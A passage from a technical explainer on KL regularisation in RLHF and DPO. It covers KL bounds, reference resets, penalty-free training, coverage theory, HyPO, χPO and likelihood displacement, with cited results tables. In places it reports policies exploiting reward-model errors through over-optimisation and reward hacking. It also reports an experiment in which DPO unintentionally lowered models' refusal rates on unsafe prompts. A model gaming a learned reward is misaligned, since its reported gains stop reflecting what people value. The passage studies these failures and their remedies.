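The bound is loose because it allows for a reference that always gets the lowest score and a policy that always gets the highest. If the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the middle expression limits the KL to 5 nats. With these values of R′ and β, the exact optimum's KL cannot exceed about 16 nats, and it gets that high only if about four in 100 million of the reference's responses score 1 and the rest score −1. If one response in ten scores 1 and the rest score −1, the optimum writes almost nothing but responses that score 1, and its KL is about ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

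Settings used in practice can also make the bound very high. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, used β = 0.1 and clipped reward scores at 20. For scores between −20 and 20, the bound is 400 nats.

The probabilities of individual responses can also change enormously while KL stays low, because KL is an average. Suppose the policy gives a 1% probability to one response that the reference would write e^50 (about 5 × 10²¹) times less often, and otherwise behaves like the reference. That response adds 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 to the reverse KL, and the total is about 0.49 nats. One user in a hundred would get an answer that the reference would practically never give, even though the KL is low. Song and colleagues put the general limit on the ratio between the two probabilities at exp(KL/π(y|x)), which grows extremely fast for responses that the policy seldom writes.

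At the exact optimum, however, the log-ratio of any response is r/β − log Z(x), which cannot exceed 2R′/β. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, no response becomes more than e^20 (about 485 million) times as likely. This bound still allows a large increase in the probability of a response that the reward model scores too highly, and over-optimisation exploits such errors.

### Looser anchors

Some developers set a target for the KL instead of a fixed β. The training program raises β when the measured KL is above the target and lowers β when it is below. This controls distance from the reference more directly, but a high target lets β fall towards zero while the policy is still close to the reference.

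The reference can also move during training. Xu and colleagues used an exponential moving average, shifting the reference slightly towards the current policy after each step. They reasoned that a fixed reference can hold the policy too close to the SFT model on hard tasks. With a moving reference, the penalty measures distance from a recent average of the policy, so a policy that changes slowly enough can move any distance from the SFT model with little penalty. The 2R′/β bound no longer limits that distance.

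Their ablation, on Llama-2-7B for dialogue and the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama for programming, added the moving reference to an already tuned PPO:

| Task and measure | Fixed reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.716 | 0.718 |
| APPS, introductory problems (pass@5) | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| APPS, interview problems (pass@5) | 14.6% | 18.0% |
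| APPS, competition problems (pass@5) | 7.5% | 9.1% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the programming tasks, where test cases supplied the reward. Results barely changed on the dialogue task, the only one with a learned reward model.

Xu and colleagues also varied β. In dialogue, the score was 0.705 with no penalty, about 0.72 at β = 0.05 and 0.1, and 0.629 at 0.2. On APPS, with a 13-billion-parameter model, average pass@5 was 13.0% with no penalty and peaked at 15.1% at β = 0.1. A moderate penalty helped a little in both settings, though these scores measure only performance, not what else the model lost.

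The penalty can have little effect when β is very small. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested rewards computed from the model's own confidence, with a KL coefficient of 0.005. The penalty slowed the fall in entropy and response length but did not prevent the eventual collapse.

### Training without a penalty

Several recent recipes drop the penalty, mostly in RL with automatically checked answers, where a program compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code. Shah and colleagues cite DAPO, a 2025 training system whose developers argued that removing the penalty lets the model explore more and saves memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics questions, has no KL term because two H100 GPUs could not hold both the policy and a reference model. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) also omits it.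 Prime-RL, one of the open-source training libraries that Shah and colleagues examined, appears to have removed its KL loss.

Not everyone drops the penalty even there. *Target Policy Optimization* kept a small coefficient of 0.001 for school mathematics problems. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the term in its formula and varies its strength by domain, and DeepSeek found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Shah and colleagues trained asynchronously, so the policy learned from responses written several updates earlier. Their runs became unstable without a penalty but stayed stable with K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, at a coefficient of only 0.005. They also note that regularly resetting the reference to the current policy can close the gap between runs with and without a penalty.

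A checker doesn't lose accuracy on unfamiliar text as a reward model can, because a correct answer stays correct however far the policy has drifted. This removes one of the main reasons for the penalty, though checkers also have loopholes, and drift can still damage other abilities. Training on the policy's own samples also tends to favour small changes, which may make the penalty less necessary.

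There is much less evidence that developers have dropped the penalty in reward-model RL. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still tunes a KL coefficient when it trains models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters against learned reward models, and also tests reference resets. These few recipes show that training without a penalty is an established option for checked answers, but not what share of developers use it.

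At DeepSeek, the two kinds of RL have become harder to tell apart. V3.2 trained on reasoning, agent tasks and general chat in a single RL stage. Rules and checks supplied the reward for reasoning and agent tasks, while general tasks used a generative reward model, a language model that judges each response against a written rubric. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company gave up conventional reward models that output a single number and trained the policy itself to judge responses. It still used GRPO to train specialist models, with settings close to its earlier ones. But it replaced the final mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from other models' probabilities on text it has written itself.

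## What DPO's reference term constrains, and what it leaves free

Reward-model RL measures the policy's drift from a reference model on responses the policy currently generates. DPO also uses a reference model, but its loss compares the policy with it only on responses in the dataset. For each labelled pair, the loss constrains only the ratio between the policy's probabilities for the two responses, and very different policies can have the same ratio.

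### One ratio per pair

Regrouping the terms of the DPO loss for a single pair gives

−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − β log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

The loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of its two probabilities, and the same goes for the reference. In the earlier three-response example, the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and β is 1. Suppose labellers only ever compare A with B, and choose A 73% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the implicit rewards of A and B differ by 1, which requires π(A)/π(B) = (0.5/0.4) × e, or about 3.40. C can have any probability below 1:

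| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Reverse KL (nats) | Shared objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Optimum, π* | 0.731 | 0.215 | 0.054 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Never writes C | 0.773 | 0.227 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Mostly writes C | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.900 | 0.58 | 1.77 | −1.69 |

The policy in the last row produces C 90% of the time, although C is no better than B. This policy does far worse than the untrained model on the objective DPO was derived from, but its DPO loss is as low as π*'s.

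Changing the reference probabilities to 0.05, 0.04 and 0.91 would leave every policy's loss on these labels unchanged, because A would still be 1.25 times as likely as B under the reference. So the loss can't be measuring a policy's overall distance from the reference.

A larger β doesn't ensure that the policy stays near the reference. At β = 10, the required ratio of A to B falls to 1.38, closer to the reference's 1.25, but a policy with probabilities of 0.058 for A, 0.042 for B and 0.900 for the remaining response still minimises the loss. In reward-model RL with the true reward, the same β would put the optimum within about 0.001 nats of the reference. DPO's β controls how much the relative probability of the two responses in a pair should change, but it doesn't directly constrain the rest of the distribution.

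*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as one constraint on two unknown probabilities. For example, a chosen and a rejected response might have reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, with labels that favour the chosen one ten to one. With β = 1, the loss is lowest when the chosen response is 20 times as probable as the rejected one. Both probabilities could rise, to 0.4 and 0.02, or both could fall, to 0.004 and 0.0002. The rise is limited because the two cannot add up to more than one, but both can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

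In a real language model, the unconstrained part, C in the example, is almost all of the model's output. The response about the wool jumper had a log-probability of −66 under the reference, or a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁹, so a few labelled responses of that length make up a negligible share of what the model might write.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, show how DPO loses the constraint that keeps the policy near the reference. They split the DPO loss into a part that raises preferred responses and lowers dispreferred ones, and a regulariser that doesn't depend on the labels. For any two responses, the regulariser grows as their implicit rewards move apart. Applied to every possible pair, it would keep the policy near the reference, since it reaches zero only when the two are equal. In practice, DPO applies it only to the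 labelled pairs, and in the example it has the same value for all three policies that fit the labels. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) similarly shows that the DPO problem has exactly one solution if the reference and the process that samples the pairs both give every response some probability.

### Whether RL excludes more policies

Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO allows bad policies that PPO would not. They prove that the policies PPO can reach by fitting a reward model and then solving the RL problem exactly are a proper subset of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

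One half of the proof follows from the derivation of DPO. The optimal policy for a best-fitting reward model has the same loss as that reward model. This loss is the minimum, so every PPO solution is also a DPO solution.

Xu and colleagues give an example with three responses in which DPO could reach a policy that PPO could not. The reference model gives the first two responses a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero. The dataset has one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is lowest when b is zero, for any positive a. DPO could therefore end with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9. PPO could not, because a response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability in the RL optimum.

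The counterexample works only if the reference model gives the third response a probability of exactly zero. Real language models give every token some probability, so no response is impossible. Once the third response has any reference probability, some reward model will lead RL to the same bad policy. In the example with A, B and C, a reward model could score them 1, 0 and 5.06. These scores fit the comparisons of A with B perfectly, and the exact RL optimum gives the three responses probabilities of 0.077, 0.023 and 0.900, the last row of the table. If the reward model can output any score, the two sets of policies are the same.

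A limit on the scores is what separates the methods in this setting. Suppose developers clip the scores to between −1 and 1. The most misleading reward model that still fits the labels scores B at −1, A at 0 and C at 1. RL then makes a much smaller mistake, giving C a probability of 0.30, with a reverse KL of 0.22 nats.

Xu and colleagues also tested the theorem with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each. The policy and the reward model were small neural networks, and the preference data covered only some of the 64 prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of several responses that the data did not cover, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some uncovered responses too highly, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low and the policy learned the right answers. The test shows that DPO can drift towards uncovered responses in actual training,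 but it is so small that it gives little idea of how often this happens in a language model.

### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing question of whether the reference can write a response with a measure of how well it covers one. They assume that the responses in the dataset come from the reference model. The ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) then shows how much more often the policy writes a response than the data contain it. They define two conditions:

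- Global coverage: a constant C_glo limits this ratio for every response and every possible policy.
- Local coverage: a constant C_loc limits it for every response, but only for policies within a given reverse KL of the reference.

In the three-response example, a policy that always wrote C would write it ten times as often as the reference does, so C_glo is 10. Among policies within 0.11 nats of the reference, the largest possible ratio of policy probability to reference probability is about 2.7.

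Song and colleagues then bound how far each method falls short of the best value of the shared objective. Let ε be the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses that the reference writes. The shortfall is at most of the order of

- C_glo √ε for DPO
- C_loc √ε for RL with bounded reward scores.

The local condition is enough for RL because bounded scores limit the policy's reverse KL to 2R′/β, and RL cannot end at a policy beyond that limit. DPO has no such limit, so its guarantee has to allow for every policy.

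They also prove that DPO needs global coverage. Suppose the reference model produces only two of three possible responses, and DPO learns implicit rewards that are 0.01 too low for both. With β = 1, both probabilities end up about 1% lower than they should be, and the missing 1% goes to the third response. Because the reference model never produces that response, the reverse KL is infinite and the objective is minus infinity. With β = 0.1, the same error moves nearly 10% of the probability to the third response. This counterexample is stronger than Xu and colleagues', which relied on labellers who always agree and on arbitrarily large errors in the implicit reward, because here the implicit reward is almost exactly right wherever there are data.

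RL would fail on the same counterexample if a reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. Song and colleagues assume this cannot happen, and note that developers commonly clip or normalise rewards. They see no equally natural limit for DPO's log-ratios. RL's theoretical advantage therefore depends on bounded scores as well as fresh samples.

In real models, every response has a positive reference probability, so global coverage technically holds, but C_glo is too large for the DPO bound to guarantee anything useful. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different responses of 200 tokens. At least one of them must have a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less, so C_glo is at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The bound for RL may not be much use either. Song and colleagues acknowledge that C_loc can grow exponentially with the KL, so their theorem helps only if C_loc happens to be fairly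 small.

Song and colleagues' result also shows only that a terrible policy can fit the data well. Gopalan and colleagues object that it is unclear whether DPO would ever output that policy. Training starts at the reference and moves in small steps, and a policy that fits the labels just as well may be much closer to the reference.

Collecting new comparisons of the policy's own responses as it changes can improve coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) develops a theory of this approach, and in its experiments on-policy DPO did better than offline DPO.

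### How shared parameters fill the gap

A language model uses the same parameters for every response, so an update on one preference pair also changes the probabilities of responses that nobody labelled. How the network generalises determines whatever the loss leaves open.

DPO can raise the probability of a response that no labeller saw, whether that response is good or bad. Suppose the reference gives three responses equal probability, and the network can only change their implicit rewards linearly, so that the step from the second to the third always equals the step from the first to the second. Labellers compare the first two and prefer the second, by a reward gap of 1. With β = 1, fitting those labels produces probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both labelled responses have become less likely, and the probability of the third, which no labeller saw, has doubled. If quality keeps rising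 along the line, the best response is now the most likely one, but if the third response is bad, the policy now produces it about two-thirds of the time.

Song and colleagues tested both cases. In one experiment, each of 100 responses had 16 features, the true reward was a weighted sum of those features, and the 10,000 preference pairs came from only 50 of the responses. DPO and RL both lowered the probability of the chosen responses and raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. In the other experiment, each of 500 responses had its own independent parameter and a random reward, and the pairs came from half of the responses. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although the data contained no evidence that they were good.

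Large language models presumably fall somewhere between these cases. They generalise far better than a table of independent numbers, but nobody knows whether human preferences follow the models' features as neatly as in the first experiment. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses gradually fell during DPO training, so probability did move to responses outside the data. This measurement doesn't show whether those responses were better or worse. Asadi and colleagues noticed that their best models had usually raised the probability of some unseen answers, so a method that prevented all such movement would probably lose some of DPO's benefit.

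The risk remains even with good coverage. In the earlier counterexample from Gopalan and colleagues, the reference covered all three responses equally, but the shared parameter still made the best response less likely. Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that the fit is no longer limited to rewards the policy can express. It beat ordinary DPO on held-out human preferences.

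### Anchoring the labelled responses

The fixes that need the least extra computation use only probabilities that DPO already computes. Asadi and colleagues add a penalty on the squared sum of the two log-ratios in a pair. If the chosen response becomes more likely than under the reference, the penalty favours making the rejected one less likely by a similar factor. It also discourages both from becoming less likely together. Other language models judged the resulting chat models better than those trained with DPO, for both Zephyr-7B and the 13-billion-parameter Olmo.

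Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, approximately restores the full regulariser. It pools all the unlabelled responses to a prompt into one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. For preference pairs, a simple version amounts to adding artificial ties between the pool and each labelled response. In the three-response example, C is the only unlabelled response, so the ties would determine its probability.

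They trained Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on dialogue comparisons from Anthropic. As DPO training went on, responses became much longer and the win rate fell substantially. Under PRO, both length and win rate stayed roughly level. On Mistral-7B, with the best β for each method, DPO scored 19.2% on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, and PRO scored 29.0%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the two were nearly equal, at 61.3% and 61.8%.

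Both repairs keep the probabilities of the labelled responses stable, but neither controls how probability moves among the unlabelled ones. Guo and colleagues accept this and argue that it matters little, because the total probability of the unlabelled pool is fixed and most responses in it start out extremely unlikely. For long responses, though, that pool holds practically all the probability both before and after training, so the model can still replace one kind of unlabelled response with another while the total stays fixed. PRO's good results suggest that keeping the labelled responses stable also stabilises the rest of the network, but the loss does not guarantee this.

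### Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples

Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) to constrain the policy on unlabelled responses. HyPO adds an estimate of the reverse KL to the ordinary DPO loss, computed at each step on responses sampled from the policy for some prompts. These responses need no labels or reward model. The penalty has the correct reverse-KL gradient, as K1 does when it is used in the reward.

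In the three-response example, even a very weak penalty of this kind is enough to single out the policy nearest the reference among those that fit the labels. That policy has probabilities of 0.69, 0.20 and 0.11. It differs slightly from π* because no label shows that C is as poor as B, but it scores 0.60 on the shared objective, close to the maximum of 0.62.

Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. GPT-4 judged the win rates, and the figures are averages over three runs:

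| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The penalty reduced drift by 40% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one, and summary quality improved. The remaining drift is large, because summaries had at most 53 tokens and 27 nats is therefore at least half a nat per token. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference than DPO did when Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes through the data instead of one.

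They repeated the comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training only its last four layers. On MT-Bench, a chat test, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another chat test, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO.

HyPO restores the KL penalty that DPO lacks, but its win rates on TL;DR were still below those published for PPO in a similar set-up. This suggests that the missing penalty isn't DPO's only problem. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better, and Swamy and colleagues argue that regularisation isn't the main cause of the gap. HyPO is also less convenient than DPO because it needs fresh samples. Guo and colleagues avoided these because they estimate that generating text is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training on it.

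A less compute-intensive option is to add an SFT term that keeps the probability of the reference's own responses high. This is a forward-KL penalty, and developers can generate the samples for it once, in advance. However, it mainly penalises a policy for giving low probability to responses the reference writes. A policy that puts 10% of its probability on responses the reference would never write, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a forward KL of only 0.11 nats. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO with such a term can still over-optimise.

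### Replacing KL with a stricter measure

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) adds a penalty like HyPO's to another preference method, and notes that even with a penalty on fresh samples, a low reverse KL does not guarantee a limit on the probability ratio. Huang and colleagues go further and argue that KL is the wrong measure for offline training, whether with DPO or reward-model RL.

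They use the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which, up to constants, averages the ratio π/π_ref instead of its logarithm. The difference is largest for rare responses. In the earlier example, the response that had become e⁵⁰ times as likely adds only 0.5 to the reverse KL but about 5 × 10¹⁹ to the average ratio.

Their method, χPO, follows the derivation of DPO with a penalty that combines χ² and KL. The KL part is there for a technical reason, to keep every probability above zero so that the derivation works. The result is the DPO loss with each log(π/π_ref) replaced by

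π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)

and with the difference between the two responses clipped. For a response that has become much more likely, the new first term dominates, so a given reward justifies a much smaller increase in probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the KL optimum can make a response up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely. With the combined penalty, the limit is of the order of 11.

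An example from Huang and colleagues shows what this buys. The reference writes a decent response half the time, with a true reward of 0.5. It writes two rare responses 5% of the time each, one excellent (reward 1) and one bad (reward 0), and spends the remaining 40% on other responses with zero reward. The dataset happens to contain neither rare response, and the learned reward mixes them up. Working out the exact optima for that mistaken reward gives:

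| Policy | Decent response | Bad rare response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The KL rows apply equally to DPO and to exact reward-model RL, since both would end at the same policy. With a low β, the KL penalty lets the policy exploit the error almost fully. A higher β prevents most of the damage, so χPO's advantage is small. Huang and colleagues prove that this advantage grows with the amount of data and that, even with the best β for each method, DPO approaches the decent response's reward exponentially more slowly than χPO does.

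χPO's general guarantee is that it does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. This is the aim of "pessimistic" methods in offline RL, which treat an uncertain reward as a reason for caution. The guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, and the χPO paper proves that no method can match it for general preferences, which may contain cycles.

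χPO's loss is still under-determined, however. If labellers compare only A with B in the three-response example, a policy with probabilities of 0.076, 0.024 and 0.900 fits the new loss perfectly. Huang and colleagues exclude such policies with a separate assumption, that the implicit rewards of any two responses differ by no more than a fixed amount. The new formula makes this assumption more effective, because the implicit rewards of C and B would have to differ by 13.9 instead of DPO's 5.1. But the clipping in the loss applies only to labelled pairs, so nothing in training enforces the limit for the rest.

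In practice, χPO was much harder to over-train than DPO. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on TL;DR, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, in the top row, the difference between DPO and χPO is within the noise. DPO deteriorates much more than χPO with longer training or a lower β. χPO also had a clearly lower reverse KL at the same β. Its penalty is stronger at any given β, so comparing the methods at equal β favours it. The table is therefore better evidence that χPO tolerates poor settings than that it produces a better model. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), a more recent pessimistic version of DPO, uses a separate set of preference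 data to calibrate how uncertain the learned rewards are.

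## How probabilities move during DPO training

The DPO loss constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so the policy that training reaches depends on the path it takes from the reference model. During training, the chosen response often becomes less likely along with the rejected one.

### The gradient

Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient of the DPO loss as

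∇L_DPO = −β E[σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) × (∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x))]

where r̂ is the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which cancels the minus sign. The last bracket gives the direction of the update, towards a higher log-probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. The σ term is a weight between 0 and 1. It starts at one half, because both implicit rewards are zero. It rises towards one if the policy ranks the pair wrongly and falls towards zero as the chosen response's implicit reward pulls ahead. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weight.

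The reference model appears only in the weight, so it affects the size of each pair's gradient and when that gradient fades, but not its direction.

DPO training can make the chosen response less likely, because raising its log-probability can conflict with lowering that of the rejected response. Suppose a network has a single parameter, and raising it by a small unit would raise the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and the rejected response's by 3. The direction of the update is 2 − 3 = −1, so training lowers the parameter. Each unit of decrease lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and the rejected response's by 3, so the gap between them grows by 1 and the loss improves, even though both responses become less likely.

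The chosen response can also become less likely while its gap over the rejected response grows in a model with billions of parameters. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, a small step on one pair changes the gap between those log-probabilities in proportion to ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. The chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l, which is negative whenever the overlap g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖².

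If every response had its own independent score, training on a single pair would raise the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to 1 − π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x), which is always positive. When training on a single pair lowers that probability, the cause is therefore that responses share parameters. Larger datasets add another cause, since a response can be chosen in one pair and rejected in another.

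### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It occurs when training lowers the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the training data. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

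Earlier researchers had noticed the effect and blamed limited model capacity, long responses, large numbers of training examples or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues therefore tried the simplest case they could. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

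| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
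| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the probability moved to the same word with different capitalisation or a leading space. The harmful shifts occurred when the preferred and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. Razin and colleagues found similar results when they skipped SFT and when they replaced DPO with IPO, a variant with a different loss.

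### Why similar responses cause it

A language model turns the text so far into a hidden vector and stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which also raises the score of any other token whose vector points that way.

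A simplified example shows how "Yes" can benefit. Suppose each token's vector is a single number measuring how affirmative the token is, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The chosen token, "No", minus the rejected token, "Never", is +1, so training moves the hidden state in the affirmative direction. Each unit of movement multiplies the odds of "No" against "Never" by about 2.7, which lowers the loss, but it also multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by about 7.4. Real token vectors have thousands of dimensions, and training changes them too, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same two quantities matter. The chosen token's probability falls further when its vector is more closely aligned with the rejected token's, and when the vectors of other likely tokens are more closely aligned with the chosen vector minus the rejected one.

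For longer responses, the hidden vectors along the text matter too. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected response. Razin and colleagues define a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²

The score makes the same comparison as the gradient analysis, but with hidden vectors in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in probability. The derivation assumes that training can move each hidden vector freely, and it sets a series of coefficients to one because most of them are positive in practice.

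These are strong simplifications, but the score worked well on real models. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-labelled comparisons, by their CHES score. They took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and ran DPO on each group separately. Without exception, the higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost. In the lowest-scoring group, the chosen responses became more likely. Earlier work had proposed edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, as a warning sign, but it did not predict the falls.

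High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one. This is partly an artefact, because nearly all hidden vectors in current models have positive inner products with each other, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms. Razin and colleagues filter data using a version of the score that corrects for length. Their theory is less specific about where the lost probability goes, and they found it hard to describe in general which whole responses gain it.

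### A refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues looked for practical harm in a setting where good responses are easy to tell from bad ones. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and sampled two responses per prompt from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, they marked it as the preferred response; otherwise, a reward model chose between the two.

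Training on these pairs lowered the models' refusal rates, although it was meant to raise them. On the training prompts, the rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The models already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, as in the "No" over "Never" experiment. Training made both refusals less likely and compliant answers more likely. Sampling the responses from the starting model itself did not prevent this.

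Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores made refusal rates rise instead of fall. Adding an SFT term to the loss also raised them, but by less. The CHES filter favours pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer, since pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tend to score higher. It also discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that, refusal rates fell again. An alternative was to run DPO on human-labelled responses from a wider range of models, which made the chosen responses more likely and did not reduce refusals.

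This experiment shows that displacement can defeat the purpose of training, but its conditions were unusual because every prompt was unsafe and the responses in most pairs had almost no contrast between them. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, so displacement there may usually be harmless.

### When a falling likelihood is harmless

There is a simple reason to expect the chosen responses to lose some probability. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, repeat an argument from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Developers often train the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. If that training works well, the chosen responses look like samples from the reference, and their average log-ratio is

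E[log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x))] ≈ −KL(π_ref‖π)

The right-hand side is minus the forward KL, which is zero at the start of training and negative for any policy that differs from the reference. Multiplying by β gives the average implicit reward of the chosen responses, which must therefore fall too. On this view, the fall is simply a consequence of moving away from the reference. In the earlier two-response example, moving the policy from 0.5 for each response to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the average log-probability of the reference's samples by 0.51 nats, even if the policy now favours the better response.

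Rafailov and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. As the chosen responses lost probability, win rates first rose and then fell. The researchers conclude that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even needed for improvement. However, the early rise in win rates doesn't show that the fall in likelihood itself helped.

Song and colleagues dispute the assumption behind the identity. They think it more realistic to assume that both responses in a pair come from the reference model and that the better one is chosen. The identity then applies to the average over chosen and rejected responses. That average still has to fall, but the chosen responses could gain probability while the rejected ones lose more.

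Their own explanation is that the best response may be missing from the data, as in the earlier example of three responses on a line. In Song and colleagues' version, the responses have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, and labellers compare only the first two. (The paper prints its reward weights in the other order, which would make the first response the best and contradict its conclusion.) With β = 1, DPO can fit these rewards up to a constant, and the three probabilities move from one third each to about 0.0001, 0.011 and 0.989. The policy is then close to ideal, even though the second response, which is the chosen one, has lost nearly all its probability.

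The outcome depends on whether the network's features match what people value, and the training loss doesn't measure this. Rafailov and colleagues also show an example of a bad outcome. They used SFT to train a small recurrent network on one sequence of actions, then trained it on a single preference for that sequence over another. DPO, IPO and a third variant, SLiC, all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair, with no evidence that these were any good.

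Some of the probability that DPO takes from the responses in its dataset goes to longer answers. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared token probabilities before and after DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The marker that ends a response lost the most probability of any common token. Lowering this marker's probability makes every finished response in the dataset less likely and makes the model write longer ones. With their best setting, average length rose from 205 to 359. Judged quality also rose, on a measure that corrects for length.

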